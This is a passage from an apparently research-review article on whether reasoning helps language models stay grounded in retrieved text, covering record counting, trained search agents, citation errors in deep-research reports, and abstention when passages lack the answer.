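Without thinking, Qwen found the right record barely more often than if it had picked one of the ten at random. Gemma gained less from thinking, and formatting explains only a little of the difference. The scoring program could not read 12 of Gemma's 300 record answers and 16 of its 300 counts, and marked them all wrong.

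The instructions make the difference between thinking on and off larger than it would be in ordinary use. With thinking off, the prompt for finding a record barred the model from explaining, quoting or listing, and the model could write at most 64 tokens, compared with 4,096 with thinking on. The test therefore compares working through the records in writing with not doing so, whereas an ordinary chat model might well list the records even with thinking off. When Shan and colleagues switched thinking off but told the models to list the records, they found much of the same internal pattern as with thinking on, which suggests that the list matters more than the thinking mode.

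That pattern involves attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is working on. When the model answers without thinking first, the heads that find records spread their attention over most of the records at once just before it gives its total, which blurs the signal. On texts with ten records, a simple classifier using Qwen's internal state at a record identified that record's position in the sequence only 46% of the time.

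With thinking on, the model lists the records one at a time, and its attention moves to the next record in the text before each item. Its internal states are also much easier to tell apart, and the same kind of classifier identified an item's position in the list 98% of the time.

A classifier can pick up information that the model itself never uses, so Shan and colleagues also disabled the heads that seemed to locate the next record in the task of finding a record by position. Qwen then named the correct next record 10.9% of the time, compared with 98.1% when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

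In another experiment, on plain counting, they took the internal state from one item in the list and copied it over the state of the item before. If that state tracks progress, the model should skip a record. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When they copied each item's own state back instead, Qwen skipped a record in none of its trials and Gemma in two. They describe the state as an internal counter, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The copied state also carries the record's content, so the model may have continued from a particular city rather than from a number.

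In their last intervention, the one most directly relevant to groundedness, they erased the model's internal representation of the original records after it had finished its list. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the representation of the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. The model was answering from its list, so if it had left a record out, rereading the source was unlikely to correct the answer.

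Working from notes also means that small errors add up. If the model has a probability γ of failing at each record, and the failures are independent, it counts N records correctly with probability

(1 − γ)^N.

A model with a 2% chance of failing on each record would be right about 82% of the time for ten records and 67% for twenty. Failures also become more common as the text grows. With thinking on, Gemma-4-E4B always counted five records correctly in texts of 1,000 tokens, but in texts of 20,000 tokens it was right 43% of the time, not far above the 33% without thinking.

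### Switching thinking on and off in a search system

*LIR³AG* (2025) tested ordinary multi-hop questions, which are very different from artificial records, and found that reasoning models answered them markedly better but used a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching thinking on and off in the same model, Qwen3, across several ways of retrieving text from Wikipedia.

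Plain RAG retrieves once and then answers. IRCoT alternates between writing a reasoning step and retrieving more passages. Search-o1 also searches several times, but condenses what it finds before the model continues. These three methods use only prompting, while Search-R1 trains the model with reinforcement learning to search and answer.

The table gives the percentage of answers from the 4-billion-parameter model that exactly matched a reference answer, first without thinking and then with it. The first four columns are multi-hop question sets. The average also includes three sets of questions that one passage can usually answer.

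| Method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 22.1 → 24.3 | 14.9 → 14.0 | 4.7 → 6.5 | 17.6 → 20.8 | 24.1 → 27.9 |
| IRCoT | 25.6 → 29.2 | 21.1 → 22.9 | 9.0 → 13.3 | 26.4 → 45.6 | 28.9 → 33.9 |
| Search-o1 | 27.0 → 28.3 | 19.7 → 22.6 | 8.4 → 12.2 | 23.2 → 40.0 | 29.3 → 31.7 |
| Search-R1 | 48.1 → 48.4 | 45.2 → 39.5 | 20.9 → 20.5 | 49.6 → 51.2 | 46.9 → 46.0 |

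Reasoning before answering improved the results of IRCoT and Search-o1 on every multi-hop dataset. The gains were between one and four points on the three larger datasets. They were much larger on Bamboogle, but it has only 125 questions, so IRCoT's gain there amounts to 24 more correct answers.

Thinking gave Search-R1 almost no benefit overall, and it lowered the score on 2Wiki by nearly six points. The 8-billion-parameter version also did slightly worse on average, scoring 47.8% with thinking and 49.4% without. Kim and colleagues found that training with thinking on led the model to search less and write more. Doubling the maximum reasoning length made it write still more and did not solve the problem. On a multi-hop question, a missed search can easily hurt accuracy more than extra reasoning helps, because reasoning can't supply a passage that the model never retrieved.

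Search-R1 and IRCoT both write some reasoning between searches even when thinking is off. These figures therefore measure the value of additional reasoning, and a trained agent may already reason enough without it.

With IRCoT and Search-o1, the larger model scored much higher when it used thinking. Its IRCoT average rose from 9.2% to 32.0%. But most of that gap probably reflects a malfunction, because without thinking the model often got stuck in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

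### Medical questions

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports one of the most favourable results for reasoning. The study tested 11 models on seven tasks, and asking them to think step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 87.6% to over 97%. The 86.4% figure does not measure how far hallucinations fell in each comparison.

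The study also provides little evidence about retrieved text. It describes seven tasks from a medical test set called Med-HALT. Three test reasoning by asking a model to assess a suggested answer, recognise that none of the options is correct, or deal with a nonsensical question. The other four concern papers in PubMed, an index of medical research, and ask for details such as the title of the paper with a given ID number. Only one task supplies a source text. It gives the model a paper's abstract and asks for the paper's web address, which the model would normally have to recall. The result is therefore evidence that reasoning makes answers more accurate, but not that it keeps them closer to a source text.

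Another medical evaluation found the opposite. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), models with explicit reasoning hallucinated in 68.7% of cases and those without it in 64.7%. However, the two groups contained different models, so something other than reasoning could easily explain the four-point gap. The 86.4% result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

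### Distracting passages and longer reasoning

Real search results usually include passages that look useful but aren't. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to 11 existing tests, either a random document or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three reasoning models on two sets of multi-hop questions.

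| Model | Question set | Nothing added | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 release) | MuSiQue | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 release) | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |

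Gemini lost more than half its accuracy to hard negatives, while the other two lost much less. The table shows that a strong score on clean passages is a poor guide to how a model will handle misleading ones. A model that takes its answer from a distractor is still using the supplied text, so low accuracy here doesn't mean that it fell back on memory. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better with hard negatives.

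Lee and colleagues found that giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised accuracy on clean inputs but lowered it when distractors were present. They attribute the drop partly to planning over several steps, because a guess based on a distractor can reappear in later steps.

Lee and colleagues also found that models wrote longer traces and made more errors as the distractors came to resemble the question more closely. They conclude that more reasoning often lowers accuracy when distractors are present. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a confusing passage could make a model both think longer and fail more often. To isolate the effect of length, one would have to keep the passages the same and change only how much the model may write. Kim and colleagues varied the length limit for Search-R1 and found no benefit from a higher one, but they did not vary the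 distractors. Lee and colleagues did not run the same models with thinking off, so their results can't show whether reasoning makes distraction worse or partly protects against it.

Extra text can make answers worse even when it contains useful material. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2 with only the question and 53.7 with the full set of documents as well. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 49.3 to 40 even with thinking on. The paper's explanation is that models given documents often abandon a workable line of reasoning from memory, but then fail to build a reliable one from the evidence.

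### What separates the tasks that benefit

The most plausible explanation for these findings is that reasoning helps when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally. Finding the seventh record requires keeping track of the first six, and answering the *Inception* question requires first identifying Nolan. A summary mostly restates facts already in the source, which would explain why reasoning barely changed the groundedness of summaries.

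If this is right, the benefit should grow with the number of intermediate results, and the counting experiments support this. Shan and colleagues tested 12 models or pairs of models on texts of only 1,000 tokens, where finding the records should be fairly easy. Without thinking, median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. With thinking, accuracy stayed high over a much wider range of record counts.

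They also trained two small models from scratch on a similar task, counting certain letters in scrambled Shakespeare. The models had the same design, inputs and training budget, but only one learned to list the letters before giving its count. It reached 95% accuracy, while the other levelled off at 21%. This is strong evidence that the written list caused the improvement, at least for counting.

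The evidence from real questions is more mixed. The Search-o1 results fit the explanation well, since thinking improved the 4-billion-parameter model's score on all four multi-hop sets and lowered it on all three single-passage sets. The plain RAG results do not fit, because the same model gained most from thinking on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. Its accuracy there rose from 20.7% to 31.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model showed no such gain, so thinking may have helped the smaller model pick out the relevant passage, or simply give the short answer that exact matching requires.

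Reasoning to prepare for a lookup can also make that lookup less accurate. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a long list of keys and values. They either asked directly for the value of a given key or made the model solve a maths problem to work out the key first. The models usually solved the problem, but they then retrieved the value much less accurately than when asked directly.

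The second task has an extra step, so some loss is expected. To find out where the errors arose, Whitecross and Rahimi inserted the correct key and the exact text leading up to its value into the model's output. Even when placed at the right entry, the models often copied the value incorrectly. The researchers suspect that the text produced during reasoning interferes with copying, though they have not tested this directly.

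This seems to conflict with the counting study, where reasoning made lookups more accurate. One difference is that the counting models copied each record into the trace as they found it, while in the *RecaLLM* test the trace was filled with arithmetic and the only lookup came at the end. The effect of reasoning may therefore depend on whether the trace consists of notes from the source or of other work that comes between the source and the lookup.

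Most of these tests also grade only the final answer. This is a fair test of groundedness for the artificial records, because a model can get an invented score only by reading it. It is a weaker test for questions about the real world, such as the capital of Germany, which a model may answer from memory. Reasoning before answering may improve this recall as well as the model's reading of the passages.

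## Can a reasoning model plan what to search for and how to use what it finds?

Reasoning models are better at deciding what to search for than at using what they find. When Search-R1, a model trained to search, answered multi-hop questions, 82% of its queries followed from the reasoning just before them, but only 56% of its reasoning took account of the passages it had just retrieved. Systems that write long reports make few mistakes when they summarise one document but many when they combine several. The most promising remedy so far is to attach each fact to its source and to a place in an outline before the model writes any prose.

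Planning here covers several tasks. To answer where the director of *Inception* was born, a model has to plan its search, by looking up the director first, and select evidence, by choosing the biography of Christopher Nolan over that of Steven Spielberg. If the answer is a report of several pages, the model also has to plan which facts go in each section and which source supports each fact. A model can do one of these tasks well and another badly, for example by writing a good query but then not using the result.

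### From ReAct to Search-R1

ReAct, a method from 2023, prompts a model to write reasoning before each action, such as a search. IRCoT applies a similar idea to retrieval.

In 2025, Search-R1 added training in which the model answers practice questions using a search engine and earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. The training adjusts the probability of the words the model wrote, but not of the passages it retrieved. ReSearch and DeSA, two other search agents from the same year, also learn from outcome rewards.

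Search-R1 prompts the model to reason every time it gets new information, to search any number of times, and to answer once it needs no more information. Separate tags mark the model's reasoning, its queries, the information returned by the search engine, and the model's final answer.

In a good run on the *Inception* question, the model would first write a thought that it needs the director's name. It then writes a query such as "director of Inception" and pauses while the search engine fetches passages, one of which names Nolan. In its next thought, the model writes down the name and that it still needs his birthplace. It searches for that, finds that Nolan was born in London, combines the two facts in a last thought, and answers "London".

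### Three links in a search run

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues tested whether each piece of such a run fits the piece before it. They defined three links:

- **Thought to query.** The query should follow from a gap in the model's knowledge that the preceding thought states or implies.
- **Retrieved information to thought.** The thought should be a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the passages that the model has just received.
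- **Thought to answer.** The last thought should support the final answer.

They call all three "faithfulness", but each compares two pieces of text without testing what caused the answer, so none of them is process faithfulness.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two links. For the third, a simple program checked whether the answer's words appeared in the last thought. The table shows HotpotQA results, as percentages, for agents with about 7 billion parameters.

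| Agent | Correct answers | Query follows from thought | Thought uses retrieved text | Answer appears in last thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch (Base) | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| ReSearch (Instruct) | 43.5 | 71.5 | 56.7 | 84.6 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The five agents were within three points of one another in accuracy, but the share of thoughts that used the retrieved text ranged from 16% to 59%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent's reasoning fits its evidence. Search-R1 did better on the simpler Natural Questions, where 93.5% of its queries followed from its thoughts and 68.5% of its thoughts used what it had retrieved.

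DeSA had the lowest scores on the first two links despite its competitive accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that queries failed the test mainly because the model had written nothing about what to search for next, and rarely because its plan was false or illogical. DeSA may therefore often have searched without writing down a plan, so its low scores don't necessarily mean that its reasoning was wrong.

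The version of Search-R1 trained with a format reward (an extra reward for laying out the text correctly) often went straight from receiving passages to its next query without commenting on them. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the search limit and had to answer. On Natural Questions it was right 48.8% of the time, yet its answer appeared in its last thought only 3.2% of the time.

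Most of its correct answers therefore can't have come from that last thought. The model could have read some answers directly from the passages, which were still in its input, and it may have recalled others from training. An agent can evidently give a grounded answer without relying on its written reasoning, so a low score on these links doesn't prove that the answer lacks support.

### The Samuel Sachs case

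In one of Search-R1's runs, the model overlooked a fact it had just retrieved. It was asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. It sensibly planned to find out who Louisa Goldman was and look for her husband's title, then searched for "Louisa Goldman's husband's title".

The search returned three passages. Two were identical copies of a biography of the banker Walter Sachs. According to the biography, he was born "to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman" and became a partner at Goldman Sachs in 1928. The third was about Amy Goldman Fowler, an heir and gardener.

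In its next thought, the model wrote that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband and his title. This is only half wrong, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a plain contradiction of the evidence. The biography gives no title for the husband, but it names Samuel Sachs, and a reader can infer that he was the husband because he and Louisa had a son. The model would have done better to infer this and search for Samuel Sachs next.

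The model instead wrote that it would take a "different approach" and search for Louisa Goldman herself. It then repeated its first query word for word and immediately answered "partner".

The passages describe only Walter, the son, as a partner. The model may have attributed the son's position to the father, or recalled something about Samuel Sachs from training. We can't tell which from its reasoning, because the word "partner" first appears in the answer. The model's first plan in this run was fine, but problems began when it had to revise that plan based on what it had found.

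In another run, the question was which genre Wim Schuhmacher worked in. The model's final thought settled on "parapsychology" and "Real Time Part", but it then answered "reality television", which does not follow from either.

### How well the checks agree

The 56% figure for Search-R1 depends on an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhou and colleagues checked the judge against 100 examples that one of them had labelled by hand, and it agreed on 87. This is encouraging, but a sample this small has a margin of error of about seven points, and a single labeller can make mistakes. Even if the judge is wrong 13% of the time and every error lowered Search-R1's score, the true figure would still be below 70%.

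They also trained a smaller model to imitate the verdicts of an older judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it matched the human labels on 91 of the 100 examples. When the researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 3,000 examples, the verdicts differed on about 8% of them, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Gaps of a few points, such as ReSearch's 2.2-point lead over Search-R1, are therefore too small to mean much. Search-R1 scored 61.4% in a later comparison in the same paper.

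The wording of the judge's prompt is a bigger concern. The researchers' definition requires a thought to draw a valid conclusion from the passages, but the prompt only has the judge check whether the thought "considers" them. A thought that mentions a passage but misreads it could easily pass, which would make 56% too high. The prompt could also make the figure too low, because some searches return nothing useful and a sensible agent might move on without discussing the results.

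The judge and an entailment model usually agreed on whether Search-R1's HotpotQA queries followed from the thoughts that preceded them. But when most queries pass, two checkers that passed most queries at random would also agree much of the time. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The paper reports a kappa of only 0.133, though its own pass rates imply a value nearer 0.5. At either value, the two checkers often disagree about which queries are bad.

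The checks on the last link agree least. The word match passed 77.4% of Search-R1's answers, while an entailment model passed 46.1%. Zhou and colleagues preferred the word match because the entailment model often rejected short answers that were fine. But a word match misses paraphrases and accepts an answer that the model mentioned only to rule out.

### Writing the search plan as a program

A search can be poor even when its query follows from the model's reasoning. In Search-R1, the model chooses only the words of the query, while the designers fix the type of index and the number of passages returned. Kim and colleagues' Retrieval Program Learning gives the model more control by having it write a short program for each search. One such program fetches ten documents by keyword and ten by meaning, merges and reranks them, and gives the model the top three.

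This improved average accuracy on seven question sets over Search-R1 trained on the same models, from 46.9% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 53.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the programs could use a reranker, which Search-R1 did not have, so better tools explain some of the gain. When the smaller model could write programs but search only with Search-R1's type of index, it scored 47.3%, hardly better than Search-R1. Adding keyword search raised this to 47.8%, and the full set of tools raised it to 48.7%.

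The rest of the smaller model's gain came from a training step called program mutation. An outcome reward gives little information about which part of a search caused it to fail. Kim and colleagues therefore take a program that did badly, keep its queries, and change something else, such as the type of index or the number of documents. They run the new version and, if it finds enough evidence, briefly train the model on it.

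Since the queries stay the same, the improvement suggests that the small model often had reasonable queries but searched with them poorly. However, the extra training also covers what the model writes after the search, including correct answers, which may explain part of the improvement. The larger model gained less from mutation (0.9 points) and more from the full set of tools (3.1 points).

Programs help most obviously when a question concerns a whole collection, such as which documents with some property are the most recent. A program can sort hundreds of candidates without the model having to read them all. On GlobalQA, a test of such questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.1 out of 100 for picking the right documents, compared with 13.6 for Search-R1. Both scores are low, so planning a search across many documents was still largely unsolved for models of this size in October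 2026.

### Where errors enter a long report

Deep research systems search the web and write reports with citations, often several pages long. They usually consist of several agents, each a language model with its own task. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A mistake can enter at any stage, and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) argues that such systems are difficult to evaluate from their final reports alone.

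Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, locate the stage where each error begins by comparing what each agent wrote with what it received. They don't check whether the input was correct, so an agent that accurately repeats a mistake in its input passes.

Suppose an agent receives this note: "The bridge opened in 1932 [4] and cost £4 million [7]. It is the longest in the country." The last sentence has no citation. The agent could make any of four kinds of error.

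| What the agent writes | Type of error |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1923 [4]. | Hallucination, because the note does not support the date |
| The bridge is the longest in the country [4]. | Uncited input reliance, because the note gave no source for this |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Uncited output, because the agent dropped the citation |
| The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million [4]. | Insufficient citations, because the source for the cost is missing |

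GPT-5 mini first finds the parts of the input that support a sentence, then removes any without citations and tests whether the rest still support it, and finally checks whether the sentence includes the citations it needs. Four trained annotators, working in pairs, classified 50 sentences by hand, and a third person settled disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final human one 76% of the time, which is good enough to reveal large differences between agents but not small ones.

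Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on a leading benchmark in May 2026. For each of 20 research tasks, they sampled up to ten sentences per agent. The table gives the percentage of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting snippets word for word | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
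| Summarising search results | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Writing research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Planning the report | 22.0 | – | – |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The AI-Q searcher summarises all the documents returned for a query at once, while the other two systems summarise each document separately. This probably accounts for much of AI-Q's 62% error rate, though the systems also use different models. Combining sources seems to be the hard part, as it was for Search-R1 on multi-hop questions.

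AI-Q's planner, which writes the outline, made mistakes in 22% of its sampled sentences, even though the researchers did not count missing citations as mistakes. An outline can therefore contain unsupported claims before the writing starts. MS-Agent's orchestrator writes its plan before any web search, so it can't base the plan on what the sources contain.

Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in a finished report back to its origin, starting with the agent that wrote the sentence containing it. If that agent made a mistake relative to its input, they attribute the error to it and stop. Otherwise they repeat the test on the agent that supplied the supporting text.

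This method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and none to the planner, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator. One reason for the difference is that many research notes never reach the report. Another is that the method traces each error only to the last agent that went wrong. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator. The figures therefore probably understate the damage done by earlier mistakes.

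About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached a made-up precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every task, while AI-Q and MS-Agent use a much stronger model for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think that the strength of the model matters more than how the agents are arranged. This is plausible but untested, because they did not run the same system with different models.

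An overall quality score would not have shown most of this. TrajectoryKit's reports were competitive with MS-Agent's on the benchmark's quality measure, yet their cited sources supported only 7.1% of the statements that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 58.7% for AI-Q.

Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the research notes, and the other added an instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, each change raised the share of supported statements from about 64% to 70% without lowering overall quality. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could partly be luck. Still, the snippets also raised citation precision, which measures whether the citations given are relevant, from 87.6% to 94.1%, as one would expect if the links between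 claims and sources were being lost in the research notes.

### Attaching facts to an outline before writing

Another approach is to decide what the report may state before the model starts writing. In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) first built ClaimProbe, an audit that splits a report into claims and checks each one against the retrieved evidence. It also checks whether the report includes the facts that a good answer needs, since a report could avoid errors by leaving out almost everything. Strong systems omitted key evidence and credited claims to the wrong source, even when their scores on general quality criteria stayed steady.

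Wu then built ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from its assigned facts. Each fact keeps a link to its source. Wu put ClaimWriter into three existing research systems without changing their search stages. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts.

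Because only the writer changed, the improvement can't have come from better searching. Many of these systems' errors must have arisen after they had found the evidence. The result doesn't show which part of ClaimWriter caused the improvement, since extracting separate facts, sorting them into an outline and drafting one section at a time could each help.

Other systems restrict the writing model even more. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), an entry in an annual evaluation of search systems, has a model extract claims of at most 22 words, each with the evidence that contains it. The system then turns each claim into one sentence, which may use only that claim's citations. This prevents the model from merging two claims and losing a source, as in the bridge example, though it presumably makes the prose rather choppy.

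*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) does something similar for statistical reports. Before writing any text, the system records each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength. In its worked example, adjusting for body mass index reduced the number of statistical links from 10,041 to eight, and the record allows only cautious wording because an automatic check found a possible circularity. Software copies the numbers and the direction of the effect from the record, so the language model cannot change them.

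Some systems plan the report more loosely. *FS-Researcher* (2026) finishes its research first, then removes the writer's access to the web so that the writer can take facts only from the collected notes. The writer drafts an outline and completes one section per session, because reports written in one go tended to read like lists of facts. *EviReport*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, splits the planning between two models. A reasoning model sketches a plan that covers the whole topic, and a chat model turns it into a detailed outline. This division fits the evidence that reasoning made conversation summaries more complete but no better supported.

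All these methods depend on extracting the right facts. If the model misreads a source, the report will repeat the mistake and cite the source for it. Readers are unlikely to catch every error. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% right without assistance. The experiment tested whether claims were true rather than whether the cited sources supported them, but it suggests that even experts find claims in long reports hard to assess.

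### Whether the plan guided the answer

A sensible plan followed by a matching answer does not prove that the plan produced the answer. A model that can answer "London" without searching may still write that it needs to find the director, search twice and then give that answer. The run could pass all three of Zhou and colleagues' tests even if the searches made no difference. To test whether the plan affects the answer, one could change "Nolan" to "Spielberg" in the model's written reasoning and see whether it then searches for Spielberg's birthplace and answers "Cincinnati".

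The evidence is better when software carries out the plan. A retrieval program determines which passages reach the model, because the computer runs it as written, although the model may not use those passages. The numbers in a *Provenance Before Prose* report come from the record. There is also some experimental evidence for ClaimWriter. When Wu changed the sources and had several methods update the reports, ClaimWriter carried the changed facts into the new version most often. This shows that its reports depend on the facts in the plan, at least during revision.

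The tests of Search-R1's thoughts don't provide similar evidence, because they only compare pieces of text. Zhou and colleagues also used their scores as a training reward, and the average share of thoughts that counted as using the retrieved text rose. The model may have come to rely more on the passages, or it may only have learned to mention them more often.

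## What do reasoning models do when the passages lack the answer or contradict what they know?

Thinking does not reliably make a model better at recognizing and saying that its passages lack the answer. In one test with a single round of retrieval, thinking made six models from one family correctly decline to answer more often, and made seven others do so less often by the same average amount. When the only passage contradicts what a model learned in training, most models follow the passage, often without telling the user about the conflict. Telling the model which source to trust can reverse that choice. In the one comparison below that turned thinking on and off, it made little difference to how models handled bad evidence.

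### What a good answer would be

Passages can lack the answer, contradict the model's parametric memory, or contradict one another. Researchers call both kinds of contradiction knowledge conflicts.

If the passages lack the answer, a grounded response makes that clear. The model may still have learned the answer in training, and it could reasonably give that answer to a general question as long as it states that the passages don't contain it. It should abstain if the question is about a particular contract.

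If a passage contradicts the model's memory, a grounded response gives the passage's answer. This is right when the passage is newer than the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match has to rely on the passage to name the current champions. But a model that relies on passages can also repeat a false statement that an attacker has planted. Its response is then grounded but wrong, like that of the model that took "Bonn" from an altered document.

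If the passages contradict one another, the model should report the disagreement. If it has a reason to prefer one passage, such as a later date, it should give that reason.

### Questions about items that did not exist yet

Abstention is hard to test in a retrieval system because an answer missing from the passages may still be in the model's memory. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, addressed this with the video game *Minecraft*, which regularly gains new items. They gave models the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025 and asked a mix of 700 questions that it could answer and 300 about facts from pages that players created later.

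One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages, answered eight, a number it made up.

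Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial because it rejects an assumption in the question. The model's sources end in March 2025 and don't cover what the game contains today, so it has no basis for the denial.

Thirteen of the 27 models could run with thinking on or off. For six of them, the table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model correctly abstained, first without thinking and then with it.

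| Model | No retrieval | One round of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0 → 22.2 | 35.0 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.3 → 15.6 | 52.0 → 59.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0 → 11.4 | 44.7 → 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 → 0.5 | 36.0 → 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 → 6.7 | 83.3 → 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 → 6.7 | 87.7 → 73.7 |

Without retrieval, thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average across the 13 models. The drop was statistically significant for eight of them, and none improved significantly. With one round of retrieval, the average change was only −0.9 points, because the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average while the other seven lost 11.6.

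### From "I don't know" to "that doesn't exist"

Thakur and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question with and without thinking. When the models had no retrieved passages, thinking turned 372 abstentions into denials of the question's premise and 51 such denials into abstentions. It also turned 309 abstentions into attempted answers and 132 attempted answers into abstentions.

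The same counts show why the models split with retrieval. Thinking made the Qwen3 models guess less, turning 283 attempted answers into abstentions and only 61 abstentions into attempted answers. In the other seven models, the main change was from abstaining to denying that the item exists, with 214 such changes and 52 in reverse. This is probably because a model that reasons first checks the item against everything it knows, finds no match, and concludes that the item doesn't exist. That inference would be sensible if the model had a complete list of items, but the game keeps changing.

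Premise denials are sometimes less harmful than invented answers. A player holding copper horse armor will know the model is wrong, but a software agent using the reply may not detect the error. Thakur and colleagues never told the models that the game might contain newer items, and such a warning could well reduce the denials. When they counted denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held but their findings about thinking changed, so the 14-point drop depends partly on whether "that doesn't exist" counts as admitting ignorance.

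A high abstention rate can also reflect a general reluctance to answer. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted only 78.7% of the questions answerable from the wiki. With thinking, it attempted 96.0%, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports similar caution from the same model, which declined over 58% of factual questions with thinking off. Thinking nearly doubled Qwen3 8B's correct abstentions with retrieval, but the model still attempted over 98% of the answerable questions and answered them slightly more accurately.

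Retrieval mattered more than thinking. One round of retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% across all 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, presumably because models can notice what a page leaves out, such as copper in a list of every other kind of horse armor. But letting the models search up to two more times lowered the rate to 46.4% and raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

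In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Extra text alone may cause part of this decline in abstention, since retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered it. So in agentic search, a model that keeps looking for a missing answer may eventually find something similar enough to mislead it.

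Comparing a model with thinking on and off also understates the effect of reasoning, because the model can still reason with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. The comparison may be cleaner for short factual questions, which need less reasoning.

### Reasoning training and abstention

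*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of unanswerable questions, over 35,000 of them. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it and the dose is prescribed per kilogram. A few of the 20 datasets supply a passage that lacks the answer, but the benchmark does not test retrieval.

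To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were trained from. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B from Qwen 2.5 32B. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. This held even for mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved their accuracy. When the researchers removed necessary facts from a problem, the models often invented them and solved the problem anyway.

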